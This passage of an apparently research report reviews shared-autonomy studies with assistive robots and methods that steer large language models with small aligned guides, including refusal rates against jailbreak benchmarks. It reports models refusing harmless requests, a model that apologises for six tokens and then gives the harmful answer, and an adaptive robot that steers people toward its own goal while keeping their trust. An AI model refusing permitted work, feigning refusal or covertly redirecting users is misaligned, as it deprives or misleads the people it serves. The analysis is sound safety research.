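Participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but they felt significantly less in control. One found it a little quicker after some practice and added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". When participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, blending averaged 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they compared the two directly, with 1 meaning blending and 7 meaning hindsight optimisation, the average was 2.9. Javdani and colleagues had predicted the opposite preference. Neither result was statistically significant, so with ten people the preference for blending could be chance.

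The joystick recordings suggest why people preferred different methods. Some of those who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One of them never pushed the joystick along one axis in any trial, because the robot was already moving that way for all three objects. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's assistance even when it was heading for the right object, apparently because they would have chosen a different route. At least one of them still finished sooner with that assistance, so a shorter time does not mean that the robot took the route the person wanted.

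### Feeding with four levels of autonomy

The second experiment used a commercial assistive arm for feeding, a task that matters to people who need such an arm. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied adults, aged 19 to 59, to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The robot then speared the bite and served it automatically. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six dimensions at a time, so people pressed a button to switch between three modes. Each person was to make five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. The analysis excluded one person who did not understand the instructions. One of the remaining 22 missed the blending trials because a robot finger broke.

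| Measure | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|
| Success | Hindsight optimisation beat blending and direct control |
| Time | Full autonomy was fastest, then hindsight optimisation; blending and direct control did not differ |
| Mode switches | Fewer with full autonomy and hindsight optimisation than with the other two |
| Joystick movement | Least with full autonomy, then hindsight optimisation, blending and direct control |
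| Feeling of control | Strongest with direct control, then blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy |
| Liking and ranking | Hindsight optimisation came above blending; no other pair differed |

Blending did badly because it helped only 31% of the time. The average wait for its help was longer than a whole trial with hindsight optimisation, which took 18.5 seconds. During that wait, people had to do the hardest part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, which took repeated mode switches. By the time the system was confident enough to help, one participant said, "most of the hard work was done by me". With hindsight optimisation, the robot turned the fork early because every bite required it, and eight of the 22 participants never switched modes.

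This also helps explain why opinion turned against blending in the second experiment. Grasping needed little rotation until the hand was near the object, and by then the blending system was confident. Javdani and colleagues think people give up control more willingly when the robot takes over something tedious. The result is evidence against systems that wait for a confident guess, but not against every weighted average of two commands. A blending rule that turned the fork from the start might have done much better.

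Full autonomy was the fastest method and needed no effort. On average, people still ranked it below direct control, but the difference was not significant. Many complained that they couldn't choose their food. One said it was fastest and easiest but "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Another said it made them feel inadequate.

Full autonomy's success rate also measures something different from the others. With the other three methods, people named a bite in advance, and success meant spearing it. Under full autonomy the algorithm picked the bite, so success can only have meant spearing the algorithm's choice. If its choices were unrelated to what people wanted, it would have got the wanted bite about a third of the time. The success rate therefore scores a capable policy with the wrong goal as if its goal were right.

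Even on those terms, its average success rate was slightly lower than that of hindsight optimisation, though again not significantly. The robot's estimate of a bite's position was sometimes slightly wrong. People could correct the fork's final position, but they had to struggle against hindsight optimisation, which kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place. Javdani and colleagues suggest that a robot should reduce its help when it detects such a struggle.

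Participants also assigned blame unevenly. Under full autonomy, eight failed at least once, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Under direct control, 19 failed at least once, but only two of them mentioned their own performance. The others said that the system seemed off, or blamed the joystick or their viewpoint. With blending and hindsight optimisation, participants did not blame the algorithm even for failures it had contributed to. User ratings are therefore poor evidence of whether the user or the algorithm made a mistake.

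A third experiment by Javdani and colleagues, in which a person tied ribbons around boxes while HERB stamped them, gave a similar result. Ratings depended on whether a collision had happened during the trial, and they did not differ significantly between methods once the analysis accounted for collisions. Hindsight optimisation avoided all collisions but took 65.9 seconds per trial, compared with 60.6 for a system that predicted the person's choice and then committed to a plan.

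### Small samples and recoverable mistakes

Samples of this size are normal in the field. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was ten. Small studies can detect large effects, especially when each person tries every method and so serves as their own comparison, but they are much worse at finding rare reactions. If one person in ten responded dangerously to aggressive help, a sample of eight would include no such person 43% of the time.

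Most participants were also not people who would depend on such a robot. The HERB experiment used students, the grasping experiment used people who already knew robotics, and the feeding experiment tested an arm meant for disabled people on able-bodied adults. Those adults may have had better control of a joystick than the intended users, and less reason to care about eating independently.

Practice could also change the results, and not always in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' manual group got much faster over three weeks, so a single session can exaggerate how much time autonomy saves. But some of Javdani and colleagues' participants said they disliked hindsight optimisation at first and were coming to prefer it. Most of the experiments ended before such changes could level off.

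Most importantly, the mistakes had minor consequences. When the robot was wrong, people took about 48 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help, and a missed bite meant another attempt. People could also see the arm going to the wrong object, so they noticed the mistake at once. The 16% threshold applies to mistakes of that kind, not to a robot spilling boiling water or an error in generated text that the reader can't recognise.

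### Why each party should also work alone

The HERB and grasping experiments each compared two kinds of help. Neither included unaided people in the main comparison, so the results can show which kind of help is better but not whether help is better than none. That matters because help can make people perform far worse than they would alone, as Du and colleagues' equal blend did. Compared only with an even worse blend, it would have looked like an improvement.

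Comparing a combination only with the robot can mislead in the opposite way. Zhou and colleagues tested their pretrained robot model on ten simulated tasks with altered layouts or instructions. The model alone succeeded 15.0% of the time, and the three ways of combining it with a person succeeded between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time. But people steering the arm alone succeeded 98.8% of the time. Combining the two was therefore no more reliable than leaving the person in control, but it was faster than either alone and required the person's input only 11% to 30% of the time.

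On a second benchmark, which joins five small tasks into a chain, the combination also won on success:

| | Model alone | Person alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tasks: success | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6–97.4% |
| Altered tasks: average time | 30.7 s | 46.0 s | 11.1–13.2 s |
| Chains: small tasks completed | 91.3% | 47.4% | 94.9% |
| Chains: all five completed | 63.3% | 0% | 76.7% |

There were only 30 chains, so the last row means 23 complete chains against 19 for the model alone. The person's low scores came largely from a strict time limit. With three times as long, people completed 86.8% of the small tasks, still less than the model alone. Zhou and colleagues also tried an existing automatic method of steering the same model, which lowered the share of small tasks completed to 85.6%. When a policy is already right most of the time, a correction has many more chances to spoil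 a good action than to fix a bad one.

The standard for a combination should therefore be whichever party does better alone on each measure that matters. A designer could give that party the whole job, so a combination that does worse has no advantage on that measure. A robot with the wrong goal will rarely achieve what the person wants, so the person alone becomes the standard for success. Testing the robot with the right goal is still worthwhile, because it shows whether the robot has any skill to contribute. If the robot does well on that test and the combination still fails, the fault probably lies in the goal prediction or the arbitration rule.

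When this test is applied to two language models, the guide takes the person's place. Liu and colleagues' Llama 2 pair passes on arithmetic, where the combination beat both models. On toxicity, the combination only equalled the guide, so the large model was worth adding for its arithmetic.

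## User studies: wrong assistance and mutual adaptation

In the HERB experiment, the robot's possible goals included the right object even when the robot was wrong. If a person wants something outside the robot's possible goals, the robot can't guess correctly. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for the robot to detect this and return control.

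### Detecting an unknown goal

The probability of the leading goal can't reveal that the true goal is unlisted, because the probabilities of the listed goals sum to 1 even when none of them fits. Zurek and colleagues tested this with an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, so a rule based on that probability would have given the robot full control.

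Their measure scores each listed goal separately, by how wasteful the person's movements would be if that were the goal. Let Δ be the cost of the movements so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from the current position, minus the lowest cost of the whole journey from the start. The confidence in that goal is

$$b = \frac{t\,k}{2(\lambda+\Delta)}$$

where *t* is the number of time steps, *k* is the number of dimensions in each action, and λ is a constant that stops *b* from becoming infinite when the movements are perfect. Everyone makes small errors, so Δ tends to grow with time, and the *t* in the numerator corrects for that. The robot then picks the most likely goal and, in this report's notation, sets

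$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

Suppose *tk* is 60. If λ + Δ is 10, *b* is 3 and the robot's weight is 0.67. If λ + Δ is 30 or more, *b* is at most 1 and the person has full control. When the robot has low confidence in every listed goal, it can also ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.

Eleven people, most with a technical background, used a keyboard to move a simulated arm. Their tasks were to reach for a listed goal, reach for an unlisted one, and pour from a cup at an unlisted place. They did each task without help, with Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based blending, and with the new rule. The experimenters counted key presses and measured how far the arm strayed from a path they had shown beforehand.

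On the task with the listed goal, the new rule did about as well as distance-based blending and significantly better than no help on both measures. On the two unlisted tasks, it beat distance-based blending on both measures and did about the same as no help, because the robot had left control to the participant. Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task. With the learned goals, they pressed fewer keys than without help on both tasks, but the arm moved more efficiently only on pouring.

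The sum of squared velocities would have given the wrong ranking on the pouring task. Distance-based blending had the lowest sum, which normally indicates efficient movement, but according to Zurek and colleagues, the robot was smoothly forcing people to the wrong place and preventing them from pouring.

The method depends on operators being reasonably competent. Zurek and colleagues warn that the robot may mistake a very erratic operator who wants a listed goal for someone whose goal isn't on the list. It would then withdraw its help from the people who need it most.

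### Succeeding against the wrong goal

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested a robot that never gave the user full control. They set up an arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance had no information about the cups. It inferred which of three arbitrary points the person wanted and pulled the arm towards those points. The points formed a triangle around the cups, so the assistance always pulled the arm away from the cup the person wanted.

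Thirty people made four attempts with α at 0.5 and succeeded in 35% of them. The experimenters then made the task easier for those who had done badly and harder for those who had done well, by changing both α and the arm's speed:

| Successes in first four attempts | People | First set | Second set: α and speed | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 9 of 64 (14%) | 0.2, half speed | 61 of 64 (95%) |
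| 2 | 9 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 0.5, same speed | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| 3 | 5 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.8, 1.5 times the speed | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The last row is the most surprising because, with α at 0.8, the robot's command had four times the weight of the person's, so a person could not cancel a full-strength pull by pushing the other way. A person could still change which false goal the algorithm inferred, or find a position where the arm stayed put. Several participants said they found such positions by hovering over a cup until the arm was steady, and only then started the descent. Nobody had designed these steady positions into the system. However, the five people were the most skilled of the thirty, so most users would probably have done worse.

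Some of this success may have come from people simply correcting by eye, which needs no new strategy. As evidence of learning, Aronson and Short report that people succeeded slightly more often in the last two attempts of each set than in the first two, by 0.3 successes per person over the whole session (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.56). But the nine people who stayed at the same difficulty did no better in their second set. The false goals had moved between sets, so what people learned may have applied to only one arrangement. The experiment had no group working without assistance, so it can't show how many successes the wrong assistance prevented.

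Their other experiment gives clearer evidence that people change strategy. Twenty-four people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into moving bubbles, with α at 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, their key presses affected only the algorithm's estimate of which bubble they wanted. People popped more bubbles as α rose, and they described playing differently. With equal blending (α = 0.5), 11 said they aimed for clusters of bubbles, and one "stopped caring about accuracy" because the system handled it. With α at 1, 18 said they followed the robot's lead and 10 said they pressed keys more or less at random. The recordings show that people changed direction less as the robot took more control, which is consistent with these accounts.

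This is a problem for goal inference, which usually assumes that people give the same input with assistance as without it. Someone who presses keys at random because the robot seems to be doing well gives false evidence about what they want.

### When the robot changes the person's goal

So far the person has been right about the goal. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, considered the opposite case, in which the robot knows a better way to do the task. Their robot estimates the person's goal and also the person's adaptability, meaning the probability that someone who sees the robot pursue a different goal will switch to it. (They write adaptability as α, but it has nothing to do with ceded authority.)

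The robot earned 11 points for the better goal and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step of open disagreement, so the extra point justified about three such steps. If the person kept pushing towards their own goal, the robot lowered its estimate of their adaptability and gave way. If they started to follow, it raised the estimate and continued.

Fifty-one people each used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table, three times. Every participant first chose which bottle to take, and the experimenters then designated the other one as better. One group had a robot that always went to the designated bottle, a second had one that always followed the person, and a third had the adaptive robot. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered to the designated bottle on the last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that always followed the person, only 2 of 17 ever changed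 bottles.

People who worked with the adaptive robot rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than the ratings for the robot that ignored people. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for the robot that always obeyed, though with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance and comparable trust in joint carrying and social navigation.

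The comparison with the stubborn robot has a flaw. The experimenters told the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but the study's description mentions no such warning for the group whose robot never followed inputs. Some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise.

The more serious concern is that a robot with a harmful goal could use the same procedure to persist with compliant people, yield to stubborn ones, and keep the trust of both. The bottles stood symmetrically, and the designated one was better only because the experimenters had defined it that way in the robot's program. People switched to it because the robot kept going there.

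### Letting people set α

People can also adjust the arbitration rule itself. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tune a robot arm's help between tasks. The rule had three settings: the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and that maximum. Participants said "more" or "a little less", and an operator changed the settings. When a participant reversed direction, the size of the changes halved, which kept the tuning from oscillating.

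All participants tried the maximum level of help before tuning, so they knew what it could do. Even so, in 7 of 34 tuning rounds they chose a level that was clearly slower than the maximum, and in 14 they chose one that required more switching between joystick modes. After the first task, uninjured participants reduced the help, and their performance then got worse. Injured participants increased it. This contrast is tentative because only four participants were injured, but it fits the idea that people want more help when manual control is harder for them.

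Gopinath and colleagues also found that, after tuning, the difference between the two groups' completion times was no longer significant (p = .096). They call the times "statistically equivalent", but a nonsignificant difference is not evidence of equality when one group has four people.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave 24 people a dial that let them set α at any moment. The robot always knew the right goal. In preliminary tests with α fixed in advance, higher values produced shorter paths but a weaker sense of control, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.52. Participants usually noticed a difference in α of 0.2 between two grasps but not one of 0.1. A robot might therefore gain authority in small steps without the person noticing, although the study did not test gradual changes.

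The dial settings were less informative about preferences. The dial started at 0.5, and its average stayed at or near that value in 54% of 192 attempts. In two-thirds of attempts, people never moved it. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value biased the results and that adjusting a dial while steering took too much attention. The average was near 1 in about 20% of attempts and at 0 in 5%, so some people did have strong preferences in each direction.

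### Blending goals instead of motor commands

All of these systems except Nikolaidis and colleagues' combine individual movements. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, combined goals instead, in a simulated wheelchair. Their method works as follows:

1. The person's steering sets a target two metres from the wheelchair, smoothed over the last second.
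2. The system shifts the target away from nearby obstacles and in the direction in which the target has recently been moving. Along that line, it chooses the point with the lowest collision cost.
3. A motion planner drives to the chosen point and has sole control of the motors.

In this report's terms, α is 1 for the motors, but the person keeps changing where the motors are taking them.

Twenty students drove through a doorway, once with a clear approach and once with two pedestrians standing near it. They tried to follow a path on the floor that the system could not detect. The comparison system, motor blending, averaged the person's motor commands with those of a planner that aimed for a point two metres straight ahead. Jiang and colleagues measured the greatest distance between the intended and actual paths. Goal blending followed people's intentions significantly better than motor blending,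 and people were more satisfied with it. One participant repeatedly failed to get past the pedestrians with motor blending but succeeded at the first attempt with goal blending.

Motor blending does badly near obstacles because safety rules reduce the weight given to the person's input just when precise steering matters. Goal blending avoids this conflict because the planner is already working towards what the person wants. But the experiment changed both the blending method and the planner's information. The planner in the winning system received the person's direction, while the other planner always aimed straight ahead. A fairer test would give both planners the same information.

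The result still suggests that two language models might combine better at the level of plans than of tokens. The guide could choose what the next paragraph should do and leave the wording to the large model, so the text wouldn't jump between a refusal and a set of instructions. But a base model may not follow a plan as reliably as the wheelchair's motion planner drives to a given point. The wheelchair could also check each goal against a map of obstacles, and there is no such map of harmful text.

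### Steering learned robot policies

Recent work replaces the hand-built planner with a large pretrained policy, which makes the robot's mistakes more like a language model's. Zhou and colleagues compared three arbitration rules with such a policy, on tasks whose objects or instructions it was not used to. Fourteen people took part in simulation and 13 with a real arm, without knowing which rule was active. Workload is on a standard scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

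| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover by the person | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

The agreement-based rule had the highest success rate in simulation, by 9.5 percentage points, and takeover had the highest on the real arm, by 10.2. People's first choices followed the same pattern, with 7 of 14 choosing the agreement-based rule in simulation and 6 of 13 choosing takeover on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues tested each rule's success only against that of unaided people, so the order of the top two rules is uncertain. Both rules let a person overrule the policy by pushing against it, but equal blending does not.

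People used that power often, giving commands for 32% to 47% of the time, depending on the rule and setting. In a separate test with an expert user, Zhou and colleagues moved an object away from its usual place. When they moved it 15 centimetres or more, the policy succeeded 22.9% of the time alone and over 93% of the time with the user's help. The policy's skill was still useful, but the user had to notice that it was reaching for the wrong place.

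A man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced with robot arms, finished tasks faster with shared control but ranked unaided control first. On the real arm, he also rated shared control as more work. This is a single case, but like Gopinath and colleagues' results, it shows that a user can prefer a slower form of control.

*BlenDAgger* instead compares rules by how well the robot works alone after learning from people's corrections. Two of the researchers corrected a real arm over five rounds of training, either by taking full control or through adaptive blending. Afterwards, the robot trained with blending succeeded in 50% of attempts at scooping almonds, compared with 15% after takeover, and in 70% of attempts at putting a can away in a cupboard, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. In simulation, blending did better on two harder tasks (27% vs. 19% and 12% vs. 5%),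 while both methods reached about 90% on an easy one.

When 14 novices supplied the corrections, blending sped up their work and produced the better robot in three of four comparisons, though the gains were smaller. The novices did not report a clear difference in workload.

A further test, on a simulated coffee-making task, included equal blending. After three rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 5% of attempts with takeover, 15% with equal blending and 27% with adaptive blending. Equal blending, the weakest of Zhou and colleagues' rules, still produced better training data than takeover. *BlenDAgger* attributes most of the gain to blending itself, but the gap between 15% and 27% suggests that the rule matters too. The arm was also slower to follow the person's corrections with equal blending, taking 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.20 with adaptive blending and 0.15 with takeover.

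### What a frozen guide lacks

In these experiments, people helped correct the wrong assistance. They pushed harder when the robot diluted their commands, probed how it responded, and waited for steady moments. A frozen guide can't adapt this way because its probabilities depend only on the text, not on how much weight they receive. If the large model outweighs the guide's preference for refusing at one token, the guide does not raise that preference at the next one to compensate. Once the answer has begun to comply, the guide may even assign further compliance a higher probability.

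A guide would therefore probably succeed less often than people did when working with a wrong robot under the same arbitration rule. This applies especially to the rules that performed best in Zhou and colleagues' study, because they rely on someone to recognise a mistake and oppose it firmly.

A designer can build in some compensation, for example by having a program lower α whenever the large model has overridden the guide several times in a row. He and colleagues' method of training the guide on the combined output is closer to practice, but it fits the guide to one large model and to the training examples. Many people in the walkway, by contrast, coped within a few attempts with a pull they had never encountered.

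Human adaptation also has drawbacks that a frozen guide avoids. Some people relaxed once the robot seemed competent, and more than half of Nikolaidis and colleagues' third group ended up pursuing the robot's goal. The large model's text can mislead a guide within one answer, but the guide starts the next conversation unchanged.

To measure how much compensation contributes to success, researchers could record how people steer without assistance, build a fixed model of that behaviour, and pair the model with a robot that has the wrong goal. The difference between the model's success rate and that of live users would be the contribution of compensation, which a frozen guide cannot provide. None of these studies made that comparison.

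## Language-model experiments: combining the models at every token

A guide that never adapts is easy to test because experimenters can run the same pair of models on hundreds of prompts and compare the result with each model alone. Few experiments report all four scores needed for a full comparison: the combined models, the two models alone, and the large model after its own alignment training. The last score shows what a developer gives up by steering the large model instead of training it.

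### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. They used three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion respectively. Each system answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They used GPT-4 to rate how helpful the answers were and to count their factual errors.

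The results are scaled so that the guide scores 0 and the directly tuned large model scores 1. On average, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy and a smaller gain in helpfulness. The reverse combination, a small base model with the shift from large-scale fine-tuning, mainly improved helpfulness. This fits the view that knowledge comes from pretraining and the habit of answering well comes from fine-tuning. The comparison includes three of the four scores, leaving out the large base model alone.

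The accuracy figures come from fact-checking by GPT-4. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error in only 61% of 100 answers. Mitchell and colleagues re-examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so GPT-4 was probably the better checker, but 30 is a small sample.

They also trained one small guide purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, then blended the two guides' shifts. Changing the blend smoothly traded one quality against the other, so a developer could choose a balance at the time of use without retraining. Applying the same blends to a 70-billion-parameter base model instead of a 7-billion one improved the whole trade-off.

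### Proxy tuning

Liu and colleagues used the same formula and reported all four scores. These are the results for Llama 2, with a 7-billion-parameter guide and a 70-billion-parameter large model:

| Test | Large base alone | Guide alone | Combination | Large, directly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate against an older OpenAI model) | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
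| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, free answers both true and informative | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed, on average, 88% of the gap between the large base model and its directly aligned version, and 91% for a 13-billion-parameter model. These percentages overstate the benefit of combining the models. If we apply the same calculation to the guide's own scores, the guide alone closes about 76% of the gap at the larger size and 87% at the smaller one.

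Measuring from the guide's score, as Mitchell and colleagues did, is more informative. By that measure, adding the 70-billion-parameter model closed 70% of the remaining gap on open-ended instructions, 31% on arithmetic and 27% on multiple-choice questions.

On misleading open-ended questions, the combination gave true answers more often than the directly aligned model (92.3% against 85.8%) and informative answers slightly less often (92.8% against 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model directly may damage some of its knowledge, while steering it leaves that knowledge intact.

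The method did worse when the guide was a specialist. Liu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on computer code and used it to steer general base models. The scores show how often at least one of ten attempts was correct:

| Test | Large model | Large base alone | Guide alone | Combination | Large, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python functions | 13 billion | 33.7% | 68.9% | 65.7% | 78.6% |
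| Short Python functions | 70 billion | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Problems from a programming forum | 13 billion | 26.2% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 56.9% |
| Problems from a programming forum | 70 billion | 43.9% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

In three of the four rows, the guide alone outperformed the combination. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a small model has specialised. Here the guide held the relevant knowledge, which the large model normally supplies. On trivia questions, where a large model's knowledge clearly helps, the 70-billion-parameter combination scored 62.7%, ahead of the guide's 55.8% and almost level with direct tuning at 63.1%.

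### Letting the large model propose and the guide choose

*Weak-to-Strong Search* uses a small aligned model and its untuned version to score text, and leaves the large model's probabilities alone. In a typical setting, it keeps four partial answers and repeats these steps:

1. The large model writes four continuations of each partial answer, each five tokens long, which makes 16 candidates.
2. The system scores each candidate by the logarithm of its probability under the guide minus the logarithm of its probability under the guide's untuned version.
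3. It keeps the four candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.

When all the answers are complete, it returns the one with the highest score. Since the models exchange only text, they don't need to share a vocabulary (the set of tokens a model can produce), and the large model can be one available only through an online service.

The main test used 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. The search raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the guides alone won only about 10% of the time. Both large models already followed instructions, so the result shows that weak guides can improve an aligned model, which is easier than aligning a base model. The test did not compare the search with directly tuned versions of the large models, because the guides' training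 was nearly impossible to reproduce on them.

In a simpler test on base models, guides with only 124 million parameters improved summaries almost as much as direct tuning did. Proxy tuning did better than the search at making film reviews positive, once the experimenters had picked the best strength for proxy tuning. According to *Weak-to-Strong Search*, this is because changing a review's tone takes only a few words, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

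The guide can choose only among the continuations that the large model writes. If 1% of those continuations are harmless, 16 independent attempts will include a harmless one only 15% of the time. Proxy tuning avoids this limit because it can make a very unlikely token the most likely one. Liu and colleagues' guide had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and the large models it steered did so in over 99.7% of their solutions, though they had never been trained on that format.

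### Models with different vocabularies

Proxy tuning adds scores token by token, so all three models must use the same set of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a byte has 256 possible values.

To predict the next byte, the system finds every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text so far, including sequences whose last token extends past it. It then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that continue with the same byte. After "hypot", for example, "hypothesis" and "hypothetical" both count towards "h", and "hypotenuse" counts towards "e". Once every model gives probabilities for the same 256 byte values, the proxy-tuning formula works as before.

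The experiment paired a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 guide and its base version with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. There is no score for a directly tuned Llama:

| Test | Large base alone | Guide alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

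The arithmetic score is probably the best evidence that two models can do together what neither can do alone. The base model saw five worked examples before each problem, which gave a fair test of its skill, and the combination still beat it by 21 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' base models had no such examples, which partly explains their very low scores. The multiple-choice result is less clear because the base model had no examples there either, and its 27.8% is barely better than guessing among four options. On open-ended instructions, the large model added nothing to the guide.

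### AlignBeam

Specialist training often weakens a model's refusals, so that a medical model may answer a question about drug abuse because it looks like a clinical one. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam to restore those refusals without retraining. Their guide was a 3-billion-parameter aligned model from the Qwen family, and in most tests it steered models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. AlignBeam works as follows:

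1. Both models read the request and predict the first token of the answer.
2. The system takes the guide's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text and looks for the same text in the large model's vocabulary. It drops any token that the large model would split into several, which happens to about 12% of tokens when the models come from different families.
3. For each remaining token, it averages the two models' probabilities with equal weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
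4. The three most likely tokens start three separate answers, called beams.
5. The system extends each beam to six tokens, repeating steps 2 and 3 at each position and always taking the most likely token.
6. The large model completes all three answers alone.
7. A judge, which is another copy of the guide's model, rates each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest.

Chawla and colleagues call this mixing logits, but the formula averages probabilities. An ordinary average does not let the guide exclude a token, whereas AlignBeam excludes any token outside the guide's top 50 from the first six positions, however high its probability under the large model.

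For the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, the share of answers to harmful requests that the benchmarks' own judges considered harmless was:

| Harmful requests | Large base alone | Combination | Large, directly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench-Standard | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% |

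Chawla and colleagues give no score for the guide alone, so it's unclear whether the combination was as safe as the guide. The base model's scores are also misleadingly high, because the judges count incoherent text as harmless. They therefore prefer to count answers that contain one of 22 typical refusal phrases. By that measure, refusals rose from 17.5% to 94.4% on AdvBench and from 15.0% to 79.6% on HarmBench-Standard. However, this measure counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

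This happened with a mathematics model, which wrote a refusal for the first six tokens and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues had to extend the guide's involvement to 20 tokens for that model, and even this did not fully solve the problem. A large model can evidently revert to its original behavior soon after the guide stops intervening. An oscillation would also require the guide to intervene again, which AlignBeam's guide never does.

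Six tokens of guidance also did little against WildJailbreak, whose prompts spread a harmful request over several sentences of innocent-looking text. When Chawla and colleagues applied AlignBeam to the directly aligned version of Llama, its WildJailbreak score fell from 62.2% to 52.0%. A weak guide can therefore make a better-aligned model less safe.

### How much the guide's alignment contributes

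To separate the effect of the guide's alignment from that of the procedure, Chawla and colleagues replaced the aligned guide with its own base model, which has the same size but no alignment training. The refusal rates, counted by phrases, were:

| Requests | Large base alone | With unaligned guide | With aligned guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 17.5% | 69.4% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench-Standard (harmful) | 15.0% | 52.1% | 79.6% |
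| HarmBench-Contextual (harmful) | 8.1% | 38.7% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful) | 10.9% | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 11.0% | 25.4% | 22.3% |

Alignment accounts for a third of the total gain on AdvBench and just over half on HarmBench-Contextual. The procedure produced the rest, but it also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests. Adding alignment raised refusals of harmful requests by 25 to 40 points and slightly lowered refusals of harmless ones, so it helped the model tell them apart.

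The test probably understates what alignment contributes, because the version with the unaligned guide still involved some alignment. An aligned model still chose among the three answers, and AlignBeam's guide normally reads a short safety instruction first. The unaligned guide may also have learned to refuse during pretraining. A larger Qwen base model refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests without a guide.

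Chawla and colleagues also tried removing the judge while keeping the aligned guide, and refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same or rose slightly. This result doesn't show how much the judge matters with an unaligned guide. The judge's choice makes little difference if most or all of the three answers are refusals, but it could matter a great deal when only one is.

Starting every answer with the fixed refusal "I cannot comply with that request because" is much simpler than AlignBeam and did about as well. It gave refusal rates of 97.7% on AdvBench, 82.0% on HarmBench-Standard and 23.7% on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. A base model tends to continue a refusal it is given, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the guide detected harm.

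In proxy tuning, replacing the guide with its own base version leaves the large model's output unchanged, because the difference between the two is then zero. All of proxy tuning's effect therefore comes from what the guide learned in fine-tuning, though that includes answering in the right format as well as avoiding harm.

### Refusing harmless requests

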